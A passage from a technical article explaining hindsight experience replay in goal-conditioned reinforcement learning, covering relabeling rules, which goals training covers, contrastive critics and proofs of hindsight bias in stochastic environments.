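# Hindsight relabeling and the goals an agent never achieved in training

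## Goal-conditioned learning and hindsight relabeling

Hindsight relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning for training one agent to reach many different goals. When an agent aims for one goal and ends up somewhere else, it has still produced a record of how to get there. The training procedure replaces the original goal in that record with one the agent reached, then trains on the result. The standard form, usually called HER, comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

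Nine years later, HER is still the usual choice for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call it "ubiquitous" in that setting.

### States, goals and values

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent that learns behavior through trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment (for a robot arm, the joint angles and the position of a box on the table) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Several next states can follow the same state and action if the environment is stochastic, but only one can if it is deterministic. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting state to a time limit.

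A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. An ordinary policy depends only on the state s, while a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input, so the agent can use a single neural network to push the box left for one goal and right for another. The commanded goal is the goal the agent has while it collects an episode.

Goals seldom specify the whole state. If the task is to move a box, the final angle of the robot's elbow is irrelevant. A function φ maps each state to the goal it satisfies. In this example, φ(s) is the position of the box. (*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a recent extension of HER, uses the symbol φ; the 2017 paper uses m.) When the agent reaches a state s, φ(s) is an achieved goal, whether or not anyone commanded it.

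The simplest reward compares the two, giving the agent r = 1 if φ(s′) = g and r = 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, because the agent receives 0 at nearly every step, but it saves the designer a lot of work. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the contrasting example of a brick-stacking system whose designers had to balance five cost terms.

A discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. The goal-conditioned value Q(s, a, g) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g. If the task ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, a route that surely takes n steps has the value γⁿ⁻¹, and in general

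Q(s, a, g) = Σₙ γⁿ⁻¹ · Pr(the agent first reaches g after n steps).

Q is thus a discounted probability of success. Lei and colleagues derive the same interpretation, up to a constant factor, for a version in which the agent stays at the goal and keeps collecting reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a reward of −1 for every step on which the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise. When success ends the task, this changes each value Q to (Q − 1)/(1 − γ) without changing the ranking of the actions. The choice of rewards can still matter in practice when a neural network is used. *SUN* (2026), a paper on novelty-seeking exploration, reports worse results with rewards of −1 and 0 than with 1 and 0.

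Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. For one goal g and one observed transition from s to s′ under action a, the update is

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b, g) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the bracket. The bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state, s′. If s′ satisfies g, the task is over and the bracket contains only the reward. When a neural network replaces the table, training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a, g) and the bracket.

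The formula uses only the transition, the goal and the reward, so it doesn't matter why the agent took action a. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, which means it can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. Modern systems use this property by keeping past transitions in a large store, called the replay buffer, and drawing random batches from it for their updates.

### Why sparse rewards give almost no signal

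If every estimate starts at 0 and the agent has never reached its commanded goal, then r = 0 and the best next value is 0, so the bracket is 0 and the update changes nothing. If the reward is instead −1 for each failed step, the estimates change, but they all fall toward the same lower limit of −1/(1 − γ), and no action ends up with a higher estimate than any other.

Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem to show how severe this difficulty can be. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target string within n steps. An episode passes through at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ strings. An agent that does not yet know how to use the target will therefore reach it in at most about one episode in 600 when n is 13, and one in 27 billion when n is 40. Encouraging the agent to visit more varied states does not help,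 because the states it visits are already varied and there are too many strings to cover. In the experiments, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

### Kaelbling's all-goals update

The idea of learning about goals other than the commanded one is much older than HER. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that receives a new destination after each errand. Her algorithm, DG-learning, estimates the expected number of steps to the goal instead of a discounted reward. In a companion paper of the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling writes its update as

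DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [ 1 + min_b DG(s′, b, g) ],

with DG equal to 0 once the agent is at g. The look-ahead depends on how s, a and s′ are related, and g enters only as a label on the table entry. So after each step the algorithm can apply the update for every possible goal, whichever one the agent was after. Kaelbling points out that the extra work does nothing for the goal the agent is currently pursuing. The gain comes when the goal changes: with all-goals updating, DG-learning needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did.

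Kaelbling conjectured that a convergence proof for DG-learning was possible, but she didn't have one. For the Q-learning form of the idea, *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) states that the estimates for all goals converge to their optimal values with probability one if every combination of state, action and goal has its own table entry, the learning rates are suitable, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

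Updating every goal at each step takes more computation as the number of goals grows. Matthews and colleagues have recently made this practical for sets of several hundred goals, but a box on a table has infinitely many possible positions. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) partly addressed this problem in *Universal Value Function Approximators* by training one network on states and goals together, so that an update for one goal also shifts the estimates for similar ones. The agent still needs a way to choose a few goals to update. Kaelbling had suggested a random subset, but a given transition fails to reach most goals picked at random. HER instead picks goals that the agent is known to have reached.

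### The HER algorithm

HER wraps around any off-policy method. With Q-learning inside, it runs as follows.

1. Command a goal g and run the current policy, with some random actions mixed in, to collect an episode s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T.
2. Store each transition in the replay buffer together with g.
3. Draw a stored transition for training. With probability 1/(k + 1), keep the commanded goal. Otherwise substitute an achieved goal g′, which the relabeling rule selects.
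4. Recompute the reward for whichever goal the transition now carries.
5. Apply the Q-learning update with that goal.

The number k is the ratio of relabeled to ordinary data, so with k = 4, one transition in five keeps its commanded goal. The 2017 algorithm added the relabeled copies to the buffer when it stored the original transitions. Later code often relabels transitions when it samples them from the buffer. For example, garage, a reinforcement learning library, relabels each sampled transition with probability 1 − 1/(1 + k), which gives the same proportions on average.

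Substituting the goal is legitimate in the sense that the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. However, step 4 requires a reward function that the program can call for any goal. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) present a set of robot tasks that OpenAI released for such research. The tasks' interface includes this function and reports the achieved goal next to the desired one at every step. They also warn that relabeled data is unusually off-policy. Ordinary replay data comes from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas HER replaces the goal, and the agent might have acted quite differently if it had been given the new one.

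A three-bit example is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts at 000 with the commanded goal 111. It flips the first bit, the second, and then the first again, passing through 100 and 110 to end at 010. Under the commanded goal, all three rewards are 0. Relabeling replaces 111 with 010, so the last transition earns a reward of 1. With α = 1, the value of flipping the first bit at 110, given goal 010, becomes 1. Updating the middle transition next gives it a value of γ, and then updating the first gives it γ². All three values are correct for this deterministic problem. The agent still has not learned that flipping the second bit at the start would have reached 010 in one step, because it never tried that.

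Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four relabeling rules. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to the middle transition of the example, from 100 to 110.

| Rule | Where the replacement goal comes from | Possible goals in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final | the last state of the episode | 010 |
| Future | a random state later in the same episode | 110 or 010 |
| Episode | a random state anywhere in the same episode | 000, 100, 110 or 010 |
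| Random | a random state from all of training so far | any string the agent has visited |

The final and future rules always substitute a goal that the agent went on to reach. The episode rule can pick a state that the agent had already passed, and the random rule can pick one from an unrelated episode. The future rule also spreads successes more widely than the final rule. In a 50-step episode that never repeats a state, the final rule rewards one transition in 50. Under the future rule, the chance that the replacement is the very next state is 1/50 for the first transition, 1/49 for the second and so on up to 1 for the last, which averages about one in eleven.

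### The 2017 experiments

On the bit-flipping problem, HER raised the longest problem the agent could solve from 13 bits to at least 50. The main tests used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a target position on a table. In the sliding task, it had to strike a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air, and half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

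The underlying learner was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), an off-policy relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Over five random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. DDPG with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states made some progress on sliding and none on the others. The authors wrote that DDPG with HER solved all three "almost perfectly", but they plotted the success rates as learning curves and gave no percentages.

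The differences between rules were smaller. Final, future and episode all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly at every k the authors tried, and random did not. Only future also solved sliding almost perfectly, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. Performance fell above 8, which the authors attributed to the shrinking share of transitions that kept their commanded goal. That share is one in nine at k = 8 and one in seventeen at k = 16. The documentation of Stable Baselines3, a software library in current use, still shows the future rule with four sampled goals in its example, and lists final and episode as alternatives but not random.

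HER helped even when the target was the same in every episode, though the agent learned faster when targets varied. Replacing the sparse reward with one based on distance to the target hurt performance, and neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER then solved any task. The authors added a penalty for overlapping objects to the sparse reward because the agent had learned to press the box into the simulated table and let the contact forces push it out onto the target.

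They also moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with about 1 cm of random error added to the observations, it succeeded in five of five. Ten trials are too few to say much about reliability. The simulated results are better supported, since Plappert and colleagues found the same advantage for HER on revised versions of the three tasks and on a simulated 24-joint hand. Turning a pen in that hand remained only partly solved.

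### Chance outcomes and unreached goals

All of these tasks are close to deterministic, so the same push from the same position sends the box to much the same place. Plappert and colleagues describe a contrasting case in which an action throws the agent into a random state and ends the episode. If there are 100 equally likely states, the action has a 1% chance of reaching any particular goal. But if training replaces the commanded goal with the state where the agent landed, the action appears to succeed every time. Kaelbling's update would record the same jump as a success for one goal and a failure for the other 99, so over many jumps the estimates would settle at the true 1%. HER chooses the goal after seeing the outcome, so most of the failures never enter the data, although the transitions that keep their commanded goals restore some of them. Plappert and colleagues thought this bias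 could in theory make training impossible in an extremely stochastic environment, but they had not noticed it in practice. That leaves open how wrong the value estimates become when outcomes depend on chance, and whether the error changes what the agent does.

A second question is whether HER can teach an agent to achieve goals it never reached in training. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) states that HER can learn only about goals that lie along the path the agent took. Andrychowicz and colleagues claim that, with a deep network, the agent can learn to achieve a goal it never observed in training. Their toy problem partly supports this. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so nearly all the targets in a test are ones the agent has never reached, yet the trained network still reaches them. But bit strings are an easy case, since each bit can be set independently and whatever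 the network learns about one carries over to every target. A robot's goals may have no such regularity, and some of them may be impossible. The network will produce a value for those too, and it is not obvious what, if anything, in its training makes that value correct.

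## Which goals relabeling trains on

Each HER update combines one stored transition with one goal. The algorithm determines how often each goal is used and with which transitions, so we can work out with arithmetic alone which goals and situations training leaves out.

### The share of achieved goals

Take an episode s₀, …, s_T with commanded goal g. With relabeled and ordinary data in the ratio k to 1, the future rule gives the transition that starts at time t the goal x with probability

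P(x | t) = 1/(k + 1) · 1[x = g] + k/(k + 1) · n(x)/(T − t).

Here 1[x = g] is 1 if x is the commanded goal and 0 otherwise, and n(x) is how many of the T − t later states in the episode satisfy x. With k = 4, achieved goals make up 80% of the labels.

Averaging over every stored visit to the same state and action gives

P(x | s, a) = 1/(k + 1) · C(x | s, a) + k/(k + 1) · F(x | s, a),

where C is the distribution of the goals commanded during those visits and F is the distribution of the goals achieved afterwards. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, derive a mixture of this form, and their experiments use the weights 0.2 and 0.8. The two parts arise in opposite orders, as Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, point out. A commanded goal exists before the episode and influences the states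 and actions that follow. A relabeled goal comes afterwards, from wherever those states and actions happened to lead. The designer can thus change C directly by commanding different goals, but can change F only by changing what the agent does.

The goal support, meaning the set of goals with a non-zero chance of appearing in training, equals the set of achieved goals only under pure relabeling, when no transition keeps its commanded goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues also replay every episode with its commanded goal, so their goal support includes every goal they commanded, reached or not. Descriptions of HER sometimes leave out these commanded goals and so make too strong a claim. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, describe HER as limited to "learning about only experienced targets", and *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* makes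 a similar claim. In all versions of HER, however, every success in the training data belongs to an achieved goal.

An unreached goal may also get very little weight. If a designer commands 1,000 goals equally often and k is 4, a goal the agent never reaches gets about one label in 5,000.

### A corridor with a one-way door

A goal may appear in training with some states and never with others, so knowing which goals appear is not enough. For example, suppose cells 0 to 9 form a corridor, and the agent moves one cell left or right per step. A one-way door between cells 4 and 5 lets the agent move right but not left. Cell 10 lies beyond the end wall and has no entrance. An agent that walks into a wall or the closed side of the door stays where it is. Every cell is a possible goal. Episodes start anywhere from cell 0 to cell 9 and last long enough to cross the corridor.

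Suppose an agent with commanded goal 10 walks from cell 2 to cell 7, where the episode ends. With k = 4, the step from 2 to 3 has goal 10 with probability 0.2 and each of the goals 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 with probability 0.16. The last step, from 6 to 7, has goal 10 with probability 0.2 and goal 7 with probability 0.8.

In the pair (2, 7), the agent is in cell 2 and the goal is cell 7. The future rule trains this pair but never trains (7, 2), because an agent in cell 7 can't get back through the door, so cell 2 never comes later in the episode. Both cells are in the goal support, so a list of training goals would not show that (7, 2) is missing.

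The agent can stand in 10 cells and there are 11 goals, so there are 110 pairs of cell and goal. The future rule covers 75 of them. From each of cells 0 to 4 it covers all ten open cells as goals, but from each of cells 5 to 9 it covers only cells 5 to 9. Of the 35 missing pairs, 25 would require going back through the door and 10 have cell 10 as the goal. Other sources of goals cover some of the missing pairs.

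| Source of the goal | Pair (2, 7) | Pair (7, 2) | Pair (7, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future rule | Yes | Never | Never |
| Episode rule | Yes | Only if the same episode passed through both cells | Never |
| Random rule | Yes | Yes, always as a failure | Never |
| Commands for all 11 cells | Yes | Yes, always as a failure | Yes, always as a failure |

Commanding only goals that the agent can reach from its starting cell won't entirely prevent training on (7, 2). An agent that starts in cell 3 with commanded goal 2 may wander through the door while exploring. A fifth of the updates on its transitions in cell 7 then keep goal 2.

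Irreversible changes are common outside toy corridors, since an agent can't unbreak a glass or unspend fuel. Zhao and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent collects a sword and a shield and can never put either down, so once it holds the sword, it can't reach any state without it. They note that the future rule pairs each state only with targets that proved reachable from it. A learner therefore never trains on "past" targets, which it can no longer reach, and may misjudge one when a planner proposes it.

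Their remedy for such targets extends the random rule of the 2017 paper. In the corridor, this rule labels a transition with any cell the agent has ever visited, so it covers 100 pairs, all but those with cell 10. Besides failures, it adds reachable goals that no single episode connects to the starting cell. If episodes last only three steps, for example, none runs from cell 2 to cell 7, so the future rule never trains (2, 7) even though the route is open. The random rule can label a step from 2 to 3 with goal 7, and other episodes supply the steps from 3 onward. Q-learning then combines these steps to learn a correct value for the whole route. However, a large share of random labels are distant or impossible goals, which may be part of why random was the weakest of the four rules in the 2017 experiments.

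### Goals that produce only failures

When a transition in cell 7 is labeled with goal 2, the reward is 0, so Q-learning moves the estimate toward γ times the best estimate for the same goal in the next cell. No cell from 5 to 9 has a route to cell 2, so no update there ever includes a reward. If the largest estimate in those cells is a positive number M, one full round of updates with a learning rate of 1 leaves no estimate above γM. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the largest estimate below 1% of M, and in the limit every estimate is 0.

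The same happens to a commanded goal of 10, but in all ten open cells. The finished table holds 0 for both left and right in every one, so it ranks neither action above the other. By comparison, with goal 7, the value in cell 2 is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for moving right and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for moving left.

With a reward of −1 for each failed step, the estimates fall to their lower limit of −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 here and means the same as 0 on the other scale. Andrychowicz and colleagues used γ = 0.98, which makes the limit −50, and they clipped the critic's training targets to between −50 and 0. If the agent instead counts steps without a discount, the estimates have no limit. Zhao and colleagues use such a count, and each update on an infeasible target raises the estimate further. They handle this with a network that outputs a histogram over distances, with 16 bins in their experiments. The last bin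 can hold all distances too large to count.

Zhang and Stadie treat the two reward scales as differing by a constant 1/(1 − γ), provided the agent keeps collecting reward after reaching the goal. But they found rewards of −1 and 0 necessary for success on the robot-arm tasks of Plappert and colleagues, the opposite of the preference in *SUN*. On five other tasks, all with discrete actions, neither scale was consistently better. The largest gap was on a lunar lander task, where the success rate was 51% with rewards of −1 and 0, and 39% with rewards of 0 and 1. The best choice seems to depend on the task and the rest of the algorithm.

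If cell 10 is sealed, a table of zeros is correct for that goal. Suppose instead that a lever in cell 9 moves the agent into cell 10, but the agent has never pulled it. The stored data are the same. If the estimate for pulling the lever also starts at 0, every estimate for goal 10 still ends at 0. But the true value of moving right from cell 7 is now 0.9² = 0.81, because the goal is three steps away. Failures alone don't show whether a goal is impossible or just hasn't been achieved yet.

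The estimate for an untried action keeps its initial value instead of decaying like the others. If that value is high, Q-learning passes it back to the neighboring cells and the agent heads for the lever. Some exploration methods use high initial values for this reason. But the designer chooses the value, and it would draw the agent just as strongly to a lever that did nothing.

### Pairs that training never samples

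When training samples a pair and finds only failures, the estimate at least has something to move toward. A pair that training never samples is a different matter. The loss for a goal-conditioned value function is a weighted sum of squared errors,

L = Σ w(s, a, x) · [Q(s, a, x) − target]²,

where the weight w(s, a, x) is the frequency with which training samples that state, action and goal. If w is 0, the term vanishes and no error there adds to the loss.

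In a table, the entry keeps its initial value, so under pure relabeling with the future rule, (7, 2) stays at 0 if it started there. This happens to be right with rewards of 0 and 1, but with rewards of −1 and 0 the error is as large as possible, because the true value is −10 and 0 is the value of an action that reaches the goal immediately.

A neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training on other pairs also changes its output for (7, 2), and that output is generalization. Suppose the network receives cell numbers as inputs and has trained on every pair that the future rule covers. To the right of the door, the agent can move left freely, so the value of moving left from cell 7 is 1 for goal 6 and 0.9 for goal 5. Continuing the pattern gives 0.81 for goal 4, 0.73 for goal 3 and 0.66 for goal 2, but all three true values are 0. Extrapolating in the same way to goal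 10, as if cell 10 were one more cell on the right, gives 0.81 for moving right from cell 7. A real network might extrapolate differently, but nothing in the training data contradicts these numbers.

HER's success on the 50-bit problem depended on the same kind of extrapolation, and the pattern held for the new targets. In the corridor, the pattern fails at the door and at the end wall. The loss on the trained pairs could be zero in both cases, so a low training loss doesn't show whether the pattern holds for new targets.

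Even for a pair it covers, the future rule can leave out an action. It covers the pair (4, 2) only with the action "left", because an agent in cell 4 can walk left to cell 2. Once the agent steps right from cell 4, it is through the door and can't return to any of cells 0 to 4 in that episode. So the future rule never uses that step to train any of those five goals, and the network gets no example in which going through the door makes a goal unreachable.

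Keeping some commanded goals can close these gaps. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, and their proof requires every combination of state, action and goal to have a positive weight. They get this from C rather than F, by assuming that the commanded goals cover the whole goal space, that the agent sometimes tries every action in every state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The door and the sealed cell violate the last assumption. In this corridor, starting in all ten open cells and commanding all eleven goals would still cover every combination, but an agent that always started in cell 6 would never see cells 0 to 4.

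### What a contrastive critic learns

Some methods train only on achieved goals. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest that hindsight relabeling can be a complete algorithm rather than an addition to one. Their method needs no reward function. It trains a critic, a network that scores a state, an action and a goal, to distinguish positive examples from negative ones. In a positive example, the goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, with states reached sooner more likely to be chosen. In a negative example, the goal is a state that the agent reached after some other, randomly chosen state and action.

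Let p(x | s, a) be the probability that a positive example for s and a has x as its goal. Let p(x) be the probability for a negative example, which is the average of p(x | s, a) over all stored states and actions. The critic's score f gives a probability σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) that an example is positive. For one combination of s, a and x, training maximizes

p(x | s, a) · log σ(f) + p(x) · log(1 − σ(f)).

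The derivative with respect to f is p(x | s, a) · (1 − σ(f)) − p(x) · σ(f). Setting it to zero gives σ(f) = p(x | s, a) / [p(x | s, a) + p(x)], and solving for f gives the best possible score,

f*(s, a, x) = log [ p(x | s, a) / p(x) ].

Suppose cell 7 accounts for 10% of all later states. If it accounts for 20% of those that follow a step right from cell 2, the best score for that step is log(20/10) ≈ 0.69. If it accounts for 5% of those that follow a step left, the best score is log(5/10) ≈ −0.69. The denominator is the same for both actions, so ranking them by score is the same as ranking them by their chance of leading to the goal.

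That chance is an average over all the goals the agent was pursuing. Eysenbach and colleagues state that their critic pools episodes with different commanded goals. So it estimates how likely the agent is to end up in cell 7 after a given step under its usual mix of goals, which may be much lower than its chance when aiming for cell 7.

For the pair (7, 2), p(x | s, a) is 0 because the agent never gets back through the door, but p(x) is positive because the agent reaches cell 2 in other situations. The best score is the logarithm of 0, or minus infinity, so negative examples keep pushing the score down, much as the random rule pushes a value down to 0. For cell 10, which the agent never reaches, p(x | s, a) and p(x) are both 0, and the ratio is 0/0. Cell 10 appears in no positive or negative examples, so both terms of the objective vanish, every score is equally good, and the optimum is undefined.

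The network still produces a score for cell 10, because it turns the state and action into one vector and the goal into another, and the inner product of the two exists for any goal. The policy has no better basis for acting on cell 10, since it trains on random goals from the replay buffer and cell 10 isn't among them. In practice, support is a matter of degree. A goal that the agent has achieved once in a million steps is inside the support, but the network estimates the ratio of two tiny probabilities for it from a handful of positive examples.

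Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one round of their method makes the policy better, or at most slightly worse, for every goal that has a positive chance of being commanded. The proof assumes a table of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter that discards episodes in which the agent would have acted very differently with the relabeled goal. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance. The guarantee can be trivial for unreached goals, because if the current policy has no chance of reaching a goal, its expected reward for that goal is 0 and any policy does at least as well.

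### From policy to labels and back

The distribution F changes during training because the policy determines which states the agent visits, those states supply the labels, and training on the labels changes the policy. The weights w in the loss above therefore depend on how the agent explores. Blier and Ollivier note of their own theorem that the measure of error HER minimizes changes when the exploration policy does.

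The loop usually helps. Suppose episodes start in cell 0 and last nine steps. An agent that moves at random reaches cell 9 only if it goes right nine times in a row, which happens once in 512 episodes. Cells 1 and 2 come up as labels far more often, so the agent learns to reach them first. Once it can walk straight to cell 5, it has four steps left, and moving at random for those steps takes it to cell 9 once in 16 episodes. Cell 9 is then 32 times as common in the data, although the relabeling rule hasn't changed. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the labels move from goals that a random agent can reach to harder ones.

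Learning from relabeled goals can also take a long time to start. If the arm never touches the box in a pushing task, every state in the episode satisfies the same goal, and relabeling produces thousands of examples of successfully leaving the box where it was. Zhang and Stadie tracked the percentage of episodes in which the achieved goal changed between the start and the end. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, this percentage often rose before the success rate did. One would expect that order if the agent has to move the box by accident before it can learn to move it on purpose, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

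In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) measured how relabeled goals shifted during training. They studied a related problem in which the agent isn't given its goal and has to find it by exploring. In one environment, a point robot looks for goals on a half-circle at a distance of 2.0. The average distance of the relabeled goals grew as the robot learned to travel further. But when the probability of relabeling was 50% or 80%, the average leveled off at about 0.5, so the training goals stayed close to the start. At 10% or 30%, the average came closer to 2.0, and these low rates often gave the best results.

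HER does best with 80% to 90% of its transitions relabeled, so this finding doesn't carry over directly to HER. Packer and colleagues explain that a HER agent receives its goal as an input, and a large enough network can learn the easy goals without giving up the best policy for the hard ones. An agent that has to search for its goal must divide its search among possible goals, and it learns to search nearby if its training set is full of nearby goals. The result still shows that heavy relabeling can leave the training goals well short of the intended ones, even at the end of training.

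Exploration widens the loop. Random actions occasionally take the agent to a new state, which becomes a label, and the agent can then return there and explore further. More varied starting states also help, as do longer episodes, since Zhao and colleagues note that short ones leave out distant targets. Commanding a goal just beyond the agent's present range can help too, if the network generalizes well enough to send the agent in the right direction. None of this can add a pair to F if the environment has no route from the state to the goal. In the corridor, exploration can bring the future rule to at most 75 pairs, after which it only changes how often each pair comes up.

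## Proofs about value estimates when outcomes depend on chance

Chance plays no part in where a step in the corridor leads. A step right from cell 2 always ends in cell 3, so knowing the goal attached to that step adds no information about its result. When outcomes depend on chance, the goal does add information. If a relabeled example has cell 7 as its goal, the agent went on to reach cell 7 in that episode, so no chance event stopped it from getting there. The resulting error in the value estimates is called hindsight bias. Blier and Ollivier link it to the psychological bias of the same name that Fischhoff described in 1975, in which knowing how something turned out changes people's judgment of how likely it was.

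### How the goal gives away the outcome

Matthews and colleagues note that the commanded goal has no effect on how the environment responds, because the agent has the goal before it acts. But HER picks the replacement goal after the environment has responded, and the response affects which goals it can pick. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of the effect.

Let g be the commanded goal, x the goal that the training example ends up with, and T the number of steps left in the episode. Q-learning gives correct averages only if the next states in its examples occur with their true probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). Among the examples with goal x, Bayes' rule gives instead

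P(s′ | s, a, x, g, T) = P(x | s′, s, a, g, T) · P(s′ | s, a, g, T) / P(x | s, a, g, T).

Two facts simplify the right-hand side. The environment ignores both the commanded goal and the clock, so P(s′ | s, a, g, T) is just P(s′ | s, a). And once the agent is in s′, its future doesn't depend on how it got there, so the probability of picking x depends on s′, the commanded goal and the T − 1 steps that remain. The result is Proposition 1 of the paper:

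P(s′ | s, a, x, g, T) = [ P(x | s′, g, T − 1) / P(x | s, a, g, T) ] · P(s′ | s, a).

The numerator of the ratio is the chance of picking x after the agent has landed in s′, with s′ among the candidates. The denominator is the same chance before the next state is known. Next states that make x more likely to be picked are therefore too common in the examples for x, and next states that make it less likely are too rare. If only one next state is possible, the two chances are equal and the ratio is 1.

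### The two-route example

The ratio can change what an agent does. In a small example, an agent can start with a risky action that reaches the goal G in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps the agent until the episode ends. It can instead take a safe route that is certain to reach G in four steps. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 0.5 for the risky action and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the safe route, so the agent should take the safe route.

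Suppose G is the commanded goal in every episode and k = 4. After a successful attempt, the example has goal G whether HER relabels it or not. After a failed attempt, relabeling replaces G with the trap, and only the one example in five that keeps its commanded goal still has goal G. Out of 100 risky attempts, training therefore sees 50 successes and 10 failures for G. It uses the other 40 failures as successful examples of how to reach the trap. The estimated value of the risky action is 50/60 ≈ 0.833, and in general it is

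p / (p + (1 − p)/(k + 1)),

where p is the true probability of success. Proposition 1 gives the same number: the chance of picking G is 1 after a success and 0.6 on average, and 0.5 · 1/0.6 ≈ 0.833.

The steps of the safe route are certain, so its estimate stays at 0.729. The agent now chooses the risky action and reaches G half the time, although the safe route would reach G every time. More data won't correct this, because each new batch contains the same distorted proportion of successes to failures.

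The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of success by k + 1, which here raises them from 1:1 to 5:1. The distortion grows if the agent also trains on other goals. Let c be the share of risky attempts that the agent makes while G is its commanded goal. A failure has goal G with probability c/(k + 1), and a success has it with probability (k + c)/(k + 1), so relabeling multiplies the odds by (k + c)/c. The table gives the estimated value of the risky action, whose true value is 0.5 throughout.

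| Share of attempts with G commanded | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the top left entry is below 0.729, so the agent gambles in every other case. If nobody ever commands G, all the examples for G are successes and the estimate is 1, however small p is. With k = 4 and G always commanded, the agent accepts any gamble whose success probability is above 0.35, although only those above 0.729 are worth taking. If G is commanded in a tenth of the attempts, the agent accepts any gamble above about 0.06.

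The error also spreads to steps that involve no chance. If another state leads to the start in one deterministic step, the correct value of that step is 0.9 · 0.729 ≈ 0.66. Q-learning instead computes 0.9 · 0.833 = 0.75, because it uses the highest estimate at the start, which is the estimate for the gamble.

### An action that is always overvalued

Blier and Ollivier turned the random-state example of Plappert and colleagues into a theorem. They take any environment with finitely many states and add one action, which sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there permanently. They prove (Theorem 1) that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. They assume that the agent sometimes tries every action and visits every state under every commanded goal.

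The proof considers a fixed point of HER, a table of values that the average update leaves unchanged. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. Once the agent is frozen, its outcome no longer depends on chance, so HER values the frozen states correctly, at 1/(1 − γ) if the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise. The value HER assigns to jumping from a state other than the goal is then γ/(1 − γ) times the share of jumps that land on the goal, among the examples with that goal. The true share is 1/S. Relabeling gives each jump the state where it landed as its goal, which adds successes and no failures, so the share in the data must exceed 1/S.

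How far the apparent success rate exceeds 1/S depends on how often each state is the commanded goal. Suppose there are 100 states, k = 4, each state is the commanded goal equally often, and the agent jumps equally often under each goal. Then p and c are both 0.01, and the formula for the odds gives an apparent success rate of 80.2% when the true rate is 1%. If one state is always the commanded goal, the apparent rate for that state is only 4.8%. Training on many goals, which is the purpose of HER, thus makes the bias much worse.

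Blier and Ollivier write that HER "will learn to always select" the jump, but Theorem 1 proves only that HER overestimates the jump's value. The agent's choice also depends on how much the alternatives are worth. With a discount of 0.9 and episodes that end at the goal, as in the two-route example, HER's estimate for the jump is 0.802. A walk that is sure to reach the goal is worth 0.81 if it takes three steps and 0.729 if it takes four. The agent would then walk to goals up to three steps away and jump for all the others.

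### Why certainty removes the bias

By Theorem 2, however, HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every state is reachable from every other. Unbiased here means that the average update is zero once the estimates equal the true values.

The proof, in Appendix B of the paper, works out how often training samples each combination of s, a, s′ and x. In general, the chance of picking x depends on s′. In a deterministic environment, s and a already fix s′, so the frequency splits into two factors,

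w(s, a, x) · P(s′ | s, a).

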